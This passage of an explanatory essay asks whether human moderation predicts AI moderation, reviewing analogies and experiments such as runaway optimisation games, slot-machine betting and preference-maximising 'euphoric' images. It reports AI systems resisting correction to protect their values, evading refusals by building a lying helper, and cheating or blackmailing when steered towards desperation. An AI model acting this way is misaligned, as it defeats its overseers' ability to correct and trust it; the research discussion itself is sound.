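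The restraints on actions that Carlsmith favours, such as a refusal to lie, may also be less fragile. Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some unusual evasion counts as a lie. If both refuse to do anything they consider dishonest, each can still trust the other in nearly every situation. Because neither is maximizing honesty, the difference between their concepts is less likely to lead to disaster. Carlsmith suspects that such restraints need less precision than long-term goals, but calls this a guess and would like the question studied more rigorously.

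### How much does moderation among the powerful prove?

Even if most powerful people are moderate, this may be only weak evidence that their values resist extremes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 95% of powerful people would stay moderate if human values resist extremes, and 80% would stay moderate if only external limits held them back.

| What a powerful person does | Chance if values resist extremes | Chance if only outer limits hold people back | Effect on the odds that values resist extremes |
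|---|---|---|---|
| Stays moderate | 95% | 80% | Multiplied by about 1.2 |
| Goes to an extreme | 5% | 20% | Divided by 4 |

If someone began by thinking the two explanations equally likely, seeing one moderate ruler would raise their probability that values resist extremes from 50% to 54%. One extreme ruler would cancel the effect of about eight moderate ones.

A larger sample helps less than we might expect. If 18 of 20 rulers stay moderate, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.4. If a historian then reclassifies one of the 18 as an extremist, the odds fall to about 0.3 times their starting value, so one debatable case can reverse the conclusion. The calculation also treats the rulers as independent cases, although many faced similar limits.

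Evidence from people with few outer limits would be stronger. Suppose 90% of people whom almost nobody could stop would stay moderate if values resist extremes, but only 30% would if outer limits were all that held people back. Seeing one such person stay moderate would triple the odds that values resist extremes. George Washington's resignation from his command is therefore better evidence than a lottery winner's decision to keep her job, although historians remember it partly because few victorious generals have done the same.

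## How do trained AI systems differ from human minds?

Even a perfect record of what people do with power would be evidence about AI systems only to the extent that those systems work like human minds. Some of the differences weaken the evidence from examples of human excess, others weaken the evidence from examples of human moderation, and a few weaken both.

### Evolution or a lifetime of learning?

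Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that his book with Yudkowsky uses an analogy to human evolution to explain why today's helpful chatbots shouldn't reassure us. Yudkowsky has argued that optimizing minds for a simple standard does not make them pursue that standard, and that human evolution is the only observed case of such optimization.

Turner replies in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* that children provide billions of cases besides evolution. Every child's brain has an inherited reward system that responds to things like sugar and pain, and every child grows up to value something other than those rewards. AI training resembles this process more closely than it resembles evolution, because it also adjusts a single network step by step through a mixture of prediction and reinforcement. Brains and AI systems differ in many ways, but Turner argues that evolution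 differs from AI training even more in nearly all of them.

Pope (2023) estimates in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that a brain makes about 1.2 billion adjustments for each small change that selection makes to the genome, assuming two adjustments a second and a 20-year generation. Whatever a person learned and did not pass on is lost when they die. Selection therefore had almost no control over what people came to want, whereas developers adjust the network itself.

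| Process | What it changes | Who chooses what to favour | How often it makes a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genomes | Nobody | Once a generation |
| Selective breeding | Genomes | The breeder | Once a generation |
| Learning in a lifetime | One brain | Mostly inherited rewards | All the time |
| AI training | One network | The developers | Continually during training |

Pope also denies that modern tastes show a trained mind going wrong in new surroundings. A woman who loves ice cream learned her tastes in a town with ice cream shops, not on the savannah, so she and her distant ancestors come from separate "training runs". *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* adds that developers can correct a model that picks up a bad habit.

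Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence about AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining a historical case doesn't make it worthless as evidence, since otherwise we would have to discard most comparisons with the past. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, one character expects history to repeat itself, and the other answers that engineers routinely train systems for very specific tasks.

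Pope and Turner make the stronger argument about mechanism, so low birth rates and gulls' taste for giant eggs are weaker evidence about AI than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. But the evidence from learning within a human lifetime isn't fully reassuring, since Turner's own examples are people whose values departed from their rewards. Pope's point about training runs also limits the comparison with people, because developers usually stop adjusting a model's weights when they release it. The model then meets new situations with values it acquired earlier. People never stop learning, so neither their excesses nor their moderation is strong evidence about such a model.

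*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes dogs as a third comparison, because breeders, like AI developers, choose which behaviour to favour. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower levels of stress hormones and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. People, by contrast, can't choose what their brains reward, which sometimes includes cruelty and cheating. The dog example weakens the claim that an outside process can't shape what a mind cares about. But it provides little evidence about how a mind would behave with great power, and the post includes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace humanity with more devoted owners.

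### What do people inherit?

Twin studies suggest that genes shape human values more than Turner and Pope's account allows. In that account, genes play a small role, mainly by supplying simple rewards. Tinca Polderman and colleagues (2015) combined studies of 17,804 human traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, and found that genes accounted on average for 49% of the differences between people. The figure for political values is about 40%, and researchers have also found genetic influences on moral and religious values. Growing up in the same home usually made much less difference than most parents would expect.

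Genetic influence can also grow with age. Heritability estimates for intelligence rise from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Experience may still be involved, since a child who likes books will seek out more of them, but genes evidently do more than set a few rewards at birth.

These percentages describe only why people differ. Nearly everyone is born with ten fingers, and most adults with fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low even though genes cause us to grow ten. Twin studies therefore can't tell us how much of the ordinary kindness most people share is innate. But they do make it risky to assume that simple rewards and experience would produce human-like values in a machine without human genes, which modestly weakens the case for expecting AI to be as moderate as humans.

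### A reward for imagined approval

Byrnes expects powerful AI systems to be ruthless planners, so he needs to explain why most people are not. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025), he attributes much of human restraint to "approval reward", an innate part of the brain's reward system. He thinks it comes from small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain that also helps control hunger.

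Approval reward is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. A man talking to his friend Zoe feels good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems upset, so he comes to want Zoe to like him and what he does. The response then spreads to similar situations, including when Zoe is absent and he only imagines what she would think. Byrnes believes this happens thousands of times a day. It leads people to seek credit and status, but also to take pride in following a rule when nobody is watching.

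An ordinary reward would not have this effect. Suppose an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following the rules. The robot would learn to be noticed following them, but it could still break them out of sight. Its reward depends on what the engineer sees, whereas a person's approval reward depends on his own thoughts, which he can't hide from his brain.

It is less obvious why people don't gradually learn that secret wrongdoing benefits them. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a series of secret bargains. In the first, he presses a button that puts a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye and saves 100,000 people from HIV. The bargains get worse each day, until the button would destroy a planet of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a bubble tea. He refuses, although nobody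 would ever know. An AI system rewarded only for visible results might learn to accept such bargains. Each time it gained by breaking a rule unnoticed, the reward would strengthen the habit, and small violations could grow into large ones.

Byrnes offers two reasons for the difference. First, the thought of the aliens' suffering is unpleasant to him, so the bargain always has a downside for him. Second, the brain may adjust its sense of other people's feelings only when it detects a real person nearby, from a face, a voice or a touch. When he is alone, that sense still produces guilt and sympathy but stops adjusting, so years of unobserved temptation don't weaken it.

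Approval also influences long-range plans. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor in 15 years has never felt the rewards of being one. Byrnes argues that she keeps going because she feels proud now, when she tells her friends about the plan or imagines telling them. Someone starting a plan that nobody would admire doesn't get this pride. If he is right, one reason people seldom carry out bizarre schemes is that the schemes look bizarre to others.

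The same reward helps determine which of their own desires people endorse. A simple goal-seeking system that wants diamonds has a reason to keep wanting them, because that will lead to more diamonds. People, by contrast, often want to stop craving candy or start liking homework. Byrnes thinks people endorse roughly the desires that would impress their friends and idols if those friends and idols could read minds. Since many of us admire people who grow and change, we don't usually fight to keep our present values.

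What this means for AI depends on how developers build it:

- Language models learn by imitating human writing, so they show at least some of the behaviour that approval reward produces. Researchers disagree about whether that behaviour would survive large increases in ability, and Byrnes takes no side.
- Agents that learn mainly by reinforcement would have no approval reward unless programmers put it in. Nobody yet knows how to do that, and such an agent would not grow up with a human body in a human society.
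- An agent that maximizes a fixed formula could not have it at all, as far as Byrnes can tell, at least not in a form that had the same effects as in people.

Byrnes concentrated on the second kind of system because he doubted that language models would lead to AI fully as general as the human mind. But developers now commonly train language models on human text and then use a lot of reinforcement learning, so his first two cases overlap.

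The theory explains a lot, but it is still a hypothesis, because Byrnes has not established which cells are responsible or exactly how the reward works. Approval also restrains people only from acts that their imagined audience would condemn. A militant's comrades may admire him for killing, and Chinese officials exaggerated harvests partly to please Mao. Approval reward could therefore produce both ordinary decency and zeal. If Byrnes is right, the case that human values usually stay moderate applies least to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement, because they would lack one of the main causes of that moderation.

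### Learning from human text

Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then train them further to act as helpful assistants. Carlsmith points out that a model therefore has concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before anyone tries to make it honest or helpful. By contrast, human minds had no concept of genetic fitness for natural selection to use. Concepts that are already present seem more likely to end up in a system's motives than concepts that are not, although a system can understand honesty without caring about it.

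People also learn much of their morality from language. One reader of Turner's post argued that human values come largely from long social negotiation, and that children absorb these values through words and connect them to their innate drives. The reader added that people's writing about morality reflects their ideals better than their behaviour does. A machine that learned from that writing might in that respect start with better examples than a child who watches adults.

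In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic take the idea further. They propose that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate a vast range of characters, as a novelist does. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the system behaves. This would explain why Claude, Anthropic's model, writes of "our ancestors" when someone asks why humans crave sugar. As further evidence, researchers find that the same patterns of activity inside the networks represent a trait in the Assistant and in characters from the training text.

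If this is right, dangerous AI behaviour should look familiar, arising more from ambition or resentment than from an incomprehensible drive. That weakens the argument that AI values will be as remote from ours as sucralose is from sugar. But human text also describes tyrants, fanatics and murderous robots, so the model can draw on bad examples as well as good ones. Human text also has few good examples for some situations an assistant faces, such as having no lasting memory or having to accept that its makers may switch it off.

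Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network only runs a simulation, and all the goals belong to the simulated character. At the other, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. In an intermediate case they describe, a system trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch between characters until one held the user's attention, even though none of the characters had that aim.

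Reinforcement learning can produce skilled pursuit of a goal without any human character to imitate, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. Marks and colleagues therefore expect that much more training of this kind could make their account less accurate. They had not noticed this happening during 2025, when developers substantially increased such training. The case for human-like motives is thus fairly good for assistants trained mostly on human text, but weaker for systems that reinforcement learning has changed a great deal.

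### Bodies, death and copies

People stop feeling hungry when their stomachs are full, but a computer chip has no similar stopping point. Developers can cap a reward, and a language model may imitate the human habit of saying "enough", but neither happens automatically. Since satiation explains much of human moderation, that moderation is weaker evidence that AI systems will be moderate too. Some of the human evidence for extremes is also weaker. AI systems have no taste buds, gut or dopamine, so obesity and heroin addiction in humans give us little reason to expect an equivalent in AI, though a system may find flaws in its own reward that have a similar effect.

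Death has limited every tyrant so far, whereas a network's weights can last as long as someone stores them. But many AI systems run for a single task and remember nothing afterwards. Carlsmith adds that companies will want systems that can plan over years, but have little commercial reason to want one that cares about the whole future of the universe. How far ahead a system's goals reach is therefore partly a choice, not just a result of how long the system could last.

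Human rulers are also limited by their dependence on helpers who might refuse, and copying AI systems removes this limit. In the earlier example of an atrocity that required 50 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refused was about 8%. If the officials were instead 50 copies of one AI system in identical circumstances, and they all decided alike, there would be a 5% chance that all of them refused and a 95% chance that none did.

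Real copies receive different instructions and information, so they would not always agree. Carlsmith expects that if a few copies of a mostly reliable system went wrong, people could use the others to help deal with them. Copying also makes a good disposition more dependable, since a system that firmly refuses to take part in atrocities would refuse in all 50 posts. It is uncertain how often copies would share a dangerous mistake.

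### Changing one's own mind

People have some control over what they will want later, as when they avoid heroin or cigarettes. An AI system with access to its own code might go further and switch off the learning that would change its desires, which is far easier than surgically altering a human brain.

An AI system would often have a reason to protect its current values from change. Byrnes compares such a system to a man who has spent years working to prevent nuclear war and is then offered a drug that would make him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man refuses because he wants the project to succeed. Turner similarly argues that a system that came to value bananas early in training would try to steer its later training so that it kept making bananas. He finds this somewhat hopeful, since a system with good values would then protect them, but a system with bad values could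 do the same.

An AI system might also use control over its training to change itself. Ethicists who conclude that eating meat is wrong often keep eating it, because their habits and tastes don't change with their conclusions. Byrnes expects that an AI system with something like approval reward could change even more than people do when it reflects, since it would have more ways to rewrite itself. AI systems may therefore lack the inconsistency that protects people from some of their worst conclusions. This is a forecast about systems with much more control over their training than people have over their brains. People's willingness to let their values change shows that even a strong incentive to preserve them is not decisive.

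### Wider search and outside correction

Searching takes far less time and effort for a machine than for a shopper, which removes one reason people settle for a good enough option. This is one of the best-supported differences between AI systems and human minds. It weakens human moderation as evidence that learned values stay moderate, wherever that moderation came from the effort of searching.

Searching through more options also exposes small errors. Image-recognition programs correctly label most new photographs, but people can find slightly altered pictures that fool a program and would not fool a human. Carlsmith takes the programs' success on ordinary photographs as a sign that strange internal concepts can work well enough outside the training examples. That is more encouraging about situations a system happens to encounter than about plans it selects from millions of candidates.

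Developers can examine a model's behaviour, change its rewards and train it again, which is a reason to expect less extreme values. Nobody corrected the jewel beetles that courted bottles, so the analogy with superstimuli is weaker here. However, correction works best for faults that people can see.

Byrnes describes a dilemma that correction does not remove. The longer training continues, the more closely a system's desires fit the reward, including the reward's mistakes. If the reward depends on human praise, the system may eventually discover that it can force people to praise it by kidnapping their families. If developers stop training early, they avoid some of this, but the system keeps whatever half-formed values it has at that point, which may apply badly to new ideas and situations. It may also resist later correction, as the disarmament campaigner resisted the drug.

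### Refusing actions instead of sharing goals

Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may have strange values and that an all-powerful system optimizing for those values might leave nothing people care about. He denies that this makes every such system dangerous. Developers can aim for a system that follows instructions and rejects certain actions, such as seizing power or resisting shutdown, whatever future it would most prefer. They do not need to build one they would trust to run the universe.

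Such a system would check whether each action follows its instructions. It would not try to obey as many instructions as possible over its lifetime, a goal that would give it a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. If told to earn money over ten years, it would plan for the long term because the instructions required it, not because it valued money for its own sake.

As with Bob and Sally's ideas of lying, the system's concepts need not match ours exactly. Carlsmith imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", which matched honesty throughout its training but differs from it in some unusual cases. Such a system may be as safe as an honest one if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it encounters.

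The main objection is again that the system may find the nearest unblocked strategy. A system that never lies might build a second system to lie for it, because the instruction to make money still gives it a reason to look for such gaps. Carlsmith notes that this problem would remain even if the system had perfectly human ideas of virtue. A large enough prize will outweigh a weak refusal to lie, but an absolute refusal may make the system too cautious to be useful.

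The objection is more serious the more routes to power the system has. Suppose each route has an independent 1% chance of not being covered by the system's refusals. The chance that the refusals cover every route is about 90% with 10 routes, 37% with 100, and 0.004% with 1,000.

Carlsmith therefore wants developers to limit what AI systems can do as well as what they are willing to do. He also wants people to use systems of intermediate ability to help find a safer approach before building anything much more powerful.

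## Do AI systems show the human patterns when tested?

Comparing brains with networks can only suggest what AI systems will do, so researchers have also started to test the systems. They have had language models keep levels in balance, play slot machines and view pictures designed to please them as much as possible. Many of the models were small or are now out of date, and none had much real power.

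### Keeping two levels steady

A thirsty person stops drinking after a few glasses and turns to other needs. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can do something similar with numbers, using two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played four games 10 times each, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model chose how much to consume or harvest, then received the new levels and its reward.

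| Game | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One set point | Keep one level near a target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two set points | Do the same for two independent levels | Both often pushed one level far above its target |
| Two open-ended goals | Divide 10 units a step between goals with diminishing returns | Both often put everything into one goal |
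| Renewable food | Harvest without harming regrowth | One took too little, the other somewhat too much |

The rewards penalized excess, as the body's set points do. In one run with two targets, GPT-4o mini was already 287 units above the second target at step 28, so it should have added nothing to that level. Instead it added 15 at step 31, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was adding 325 and was 10,984 units above the target.

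The models usually played well at first. Here is part of a run in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had two open-ended goals, A and B:

| Step | Units given to A and B | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 7 | 113 | 127 |
| 4 | 5 and 5 | 128 | 142 |
| 7 | 8 and 2 | 149 | 151 |
| 9 | 9 and 1 | 167 | 153 |
| 11 | 10 and 0 | 186 | 154 |
| 100 | 10 and 0 | 1,076 | 154 |

B was ahead at the start, so giving more to A was sensible. The totals were almost equal by step 7, but the model kept moving towards A and gave B nothing for the last 90 steps.

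Once a model had slipped like this, it rarely recovered. But some runs went well to the end, and even the greedier model in the food game never used up the supply. A hint that the goals needed balancing helped a lot, though in one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini still finished with 125 for one goal and 1,105 for the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose published examples instead of overall scores because they wanted to illustrate the failures, not rank the models, so we know that both models can end up maximizing one quantity, but not how often.

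### Maximizing or copying?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspect that language models look balanced but are biased underneath towards pursuing one thing without limit. They think the cause may be training that adds up scores for different goals. Suppose a model has 1,000 units to divide between two goals. If each goal scores the square root of the units it gets, an even split scores 44.7 in total and giving everything to one goal scores 31.6. If the total is just the sum of the units, both plans score 1,000 and the model has no reason to balance. A model trained on such sums might keep treating goals this way, even in a game whose rewards favour balance.

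A simpler explanation is that the models were continuing patterns in their own earlier moves. In the published runs they answered only with pairs of numbers, so each model built up a long list of its own moves. A program trained to continue text will tend to follow 15, 20 and 25 with 30, whatever the numbers stand for. The same tendency could explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku kept raising A's share after A had caught up. Some runs also fell into pointless cycles, such as repeatedly harvesting 2, 3 and 4 units, which this tendency explains better than greed does.

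A revised version of *BioBlue* favours this explanation, but leaves open why the runaway behaviour appears only when a model has more than one goal. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the study, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta also suggest that long, repetitive tasks may push a model into something like the boredom or stress that people write about, but they have not tested this.

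It also matters whether a model favours the same goal every time. Researchers at Anthropic separate systematic failures from erratic ones with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model should split its units equally between A and B, but it gives A 90% in half of its runs and 10% in the other half. Its average is 50%, so its bias is zero and all of its error is variance. Pihlakas and colleagues report that their models sometimes favored A to an extreme and sometimes B. An agent with a fixed obsession would not switch like this, but a powerful system that picked a new obsession each time could still do great damage.

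The games are therefore fairly good evidence that these two models handled long, repetitive tasks badly, but weak evidence that they had any unlimited goal. Newer models that reason in writing before they act might detect that a level is far too high, but Pihlakas and colleagues worry that long chains of reasoning could instead give a model more of its own text to copy.

### A losing slot machine

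Gambling tests whether a model can stop when continuing is a mistake. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models $100 each and a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time. The models could stop at any time. The machine returns an average of 90 cents for every dollar bet, so the best choice is not to play.

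When every bet was fixed at $10, the models went bankrupt in 0% to 3.1% of games, depending on the model. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, the range was 5% to 72%. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, did worst.

The models also chased their losses. When bets are fixed at $10, a loss makes the next bet a larger share of the remaining money, by about 10% on average. When models chose their own bets, that share rose by 58% after a loss. For example, a model that staked $20 out of $100 and lost would then stake about $25 of the remaining $80. The measure counts decreases as zero, so it overstates how much a typical bet grew.

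Larger bets alone would lead to more bankruptcies, so Lee and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.1-8B its freedoms one at a time.

| Who sets the stake | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The game, at $70 every round | 2% |
| The model, once, up to $70 | 5% |
| The model, every round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model, every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

The large increase came when the model could choose again after a loss. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped after one loss. Part of the difference may come from games in which it never bet, since in a repeat of the experiment LLaMA placed a bet in only 56 of 100 fixed-stake games.

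The models also became less cautious when they chose their own goals. In a second game, they could leave safely or choose among three losing investments. Models told to set their own target went bankrupt in about 36% of games, compared with 19% without that instruction. They raised their targets during play in nearly half of the games, much as the millionaires in Norton's study wanted two or three times what they had. Telling models to maximize the reward, by contrast, did not increase bankruptcies in this game.

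Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for the pattern of bets and do not claim that a model craves anything. They tested whether models imitate a reckless player by showing them an example game with escalating bets. This raised bankruptcies in only one of six comparisons. But the test covers only imitation of something in the prompt, so the models could still have learned to chase losses from the many accounts of gambling in their training text. Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that the tendency to continue a pattern also contributes here.

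A model that keeps playing a losing machine does not maximize its money. When Lee and colleagues told models to maximize expected value, the difference between free and fixed betting shrank. As in human addiction, the models keep playing because of poor control rather than patient planning. Without the goal-setting instruction, the models were also more cautious and strongly preferred the least risky of the three investments.

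### Pictures that models rank above a cure for cancer

Tinbergen's painted rod has a close counterpart in AI research. *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 study of 56 language models, set out to measure what the models like and then to build inputs they would like as much as possible. Richard Ren led the study at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

Ren's team showed a model two conversations, laid out as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They used many such answers to give every conversation a score. The method assumes that a conversation's appeal varies from one judgment to the next, with an average of μ and a spread of σ. The chance that the model picks conversation 1 over conversation 2 is then

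P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, helping with code scored 0.70 and tedious work −0.33. If both had a spread of 0.7 (an invented figure), the model would pick the coding about 85% of the time.

Hearing a user's good news scored highest, at 2.30. Jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into breaking its rules, scored lowest, at −1.63, below talking to someone in a crisis, at −1.34. Larger models gave more consistent answers, which matters because only an agent with consistent preferences can maximize them.

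The team then searched for inputs with the highest possible scores, which they called euphorics. For pictures, they started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the model's preference. According to *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* (2026), a summary of the study, a picture made for one model scored higher than the best natural image after about 75 adjustments, then levelled off well above it. The finished pictures still look like coloured static to people, but models describe them as showing kittens, baby pandas, smiling faces and a Buddha in a garden.

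The text euphorics are much less strange. One describes sunlight through leaves, fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea, and ends with the word "enough". The search found this ordinary human picture of contentment when it had to produce readable text, but it found something no person would recognize when it could change any pixel. How strange the result looks therefore depends partly on what the search is allowed to change.

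The team mixed 30 pictures with 644 written descriptions and had a model rank them. The model ranked the euphoric pictures above at least 97% of the descriptions, including those of the end of world hunger and a cure for cancer. In some artificial tests, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. The Center for AI Safety concludes that blindly maximizing what AI systems prefer would probably not lead to outcomes people want.

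This fits edge instantiation well, since the top-scoring input is something no trainer had in mind. But the models were comparing a picture they could see with a sentence about a cure, and their choice didn't affect any patients. A person might also say that a sunny afternoon made her happiest, yet still give up that afternoon to save a stranger.

### Coming back for more

Ren's team also tested whether models would seek out these pictures. Each of four unlabelled options led to a different kind of picture: euphoric, pleasant, unpleasant or deliberately horrible. The model had to try each option once, and could then choose freely. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports that over 100 rounds, three models chose the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

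The Center for AI Safety calls this addiction-like. The models learned which option they preferred and kept returning to it, but a person who found the best of four cafés would do the same. The models gave up only other pictures. Rats, too, took cocaine most heavily when they had few alternatives. A closer test of addiction would require the model to sacrifice something else it values, and measure whether the sacrifice grows with exposure. The study found a hint of this, since euphorics made models slightly more willing to go along with requests they would normally refuse.

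A picture made for one model has little or no effect on another, whereas gull chicks of two species prefer the same red rod. The pictures therefore seem to exploit quirks of a single network, which makes them poor evidence about what AI systems in general would want. Ren's team, rather than the models, searched for the pictures, much as Magnus built the spinning butterflies. The team used tools that could measure how each pixel changed a model's preference. An agent that could run such a search on itself would come much closer to wireheading than these models did.

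### Does a preference score measure pleasure?

Ren's team found that several measures moved together. The team optimized the pictures only for forced choices, but the models' ratings of their own happiness also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their writing became more cheerful. In other tests, models that could end a conversation were more likely to end low-scoring ones. If the answers were random mimicry, there would be no obvious reason for these measures to agree.

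The philosopher Iwan Williams, in *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), doubts that these tests measure pleasure, because the same results could come from preferences without feelings, judgments about what is good or bad, or playing a role. For example, a model might learn in training that some topics are inappropriate, then end conversations about them and report that they made it sad. The link between low scores and ending a conversation was also much stronger in some models than in others. Across 42 models, the average correlation between happiness ratings and forced choices was 0.47, so one accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other.

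Ren accepts that training could explain much of this behavior. Developers reward models for responses that people find emotionally appropriate, so a model may sound distressed by a jailbreak because it learned to. But he told Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that models also prefer a smaller sum of money now to a larger one later, and that as far as he knows no laboratory trains them to do this. Human writing is full of impatience about money, however, so a model could have learned this preference during pretraining. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that the models may be expressing what a helpful assistant would feel, and that this might reveal little about what is good or bad for the system behind the character.

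*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) is more optimistic about measuring such states. It proposes checking whether different measures agree, whether a state predicts behaviour outside the setting that caused it, and whether a model trained to have a different state still differs from the original when both get the same conversation. In Ren's study, different measures agree fairly well, at least in larger models.

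For the question of extremes, whether a model's preferences drive its behaviour matters more than whether it feels pleasure. Williams describes a test of this by Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity inside a network that tracked how much it preferred each task. Strengthening the pattern made the model Gemma-3-27B choose tasks it would otherwise have avoided. The same intervention had no effect in a larger model, and removing the pattern from Gemma barely changed its ordinary choices. The preference can influence behaviour, but it seems to be only one influence among several.

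### Restraint or lack of opportunity?

Researchers can also test a model's restraint by changing its internal state. Williams reports that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic strengthened a pattern linked to desperation in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the model more likely to cheat on tasks and to blackmail someone who stood in its way. Strengthening patterns for happiness or sadness made blackmail less likely. The desperation result resembles Redwood Research's point about hunger, that decent behaviour may depend on not being desperate. The blackmail took place in a test scenario, and the researchers changed the model's state directly, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would reach that state by itself.

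*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes agents that ran without an assigned task. Their behaviour was not random, and it depended on the model. Some worked steadily on projects, while others investigated their own workings or developed abstract ideas about them. These activities sound more like hobbies than the pursuit of one thing without limit. The study attributes the behaviour mainly to training on human writing.

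*OpenLife* (2026) gave six agents more freedom by running them in the open world, where they talked with people and one another on the chat service Discord. It counted a message as spontaneous if nobody else had written in the previous 15 minutes. At first the agents did little except reply. As more agents joined, they replied to one another more but still started very little themselves. The researchers then improved the software that supported independent work, and the agents became more active.

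The OpenLife agents started almost nothing, but they had few opportunities to turn down. They had almost no way to earn money and needed an allowance from the researchers to keep running. The early versions also lacked adequate software for sustained work. Their modest behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what they would do with a large income or the ability to carry out a plan over several years.
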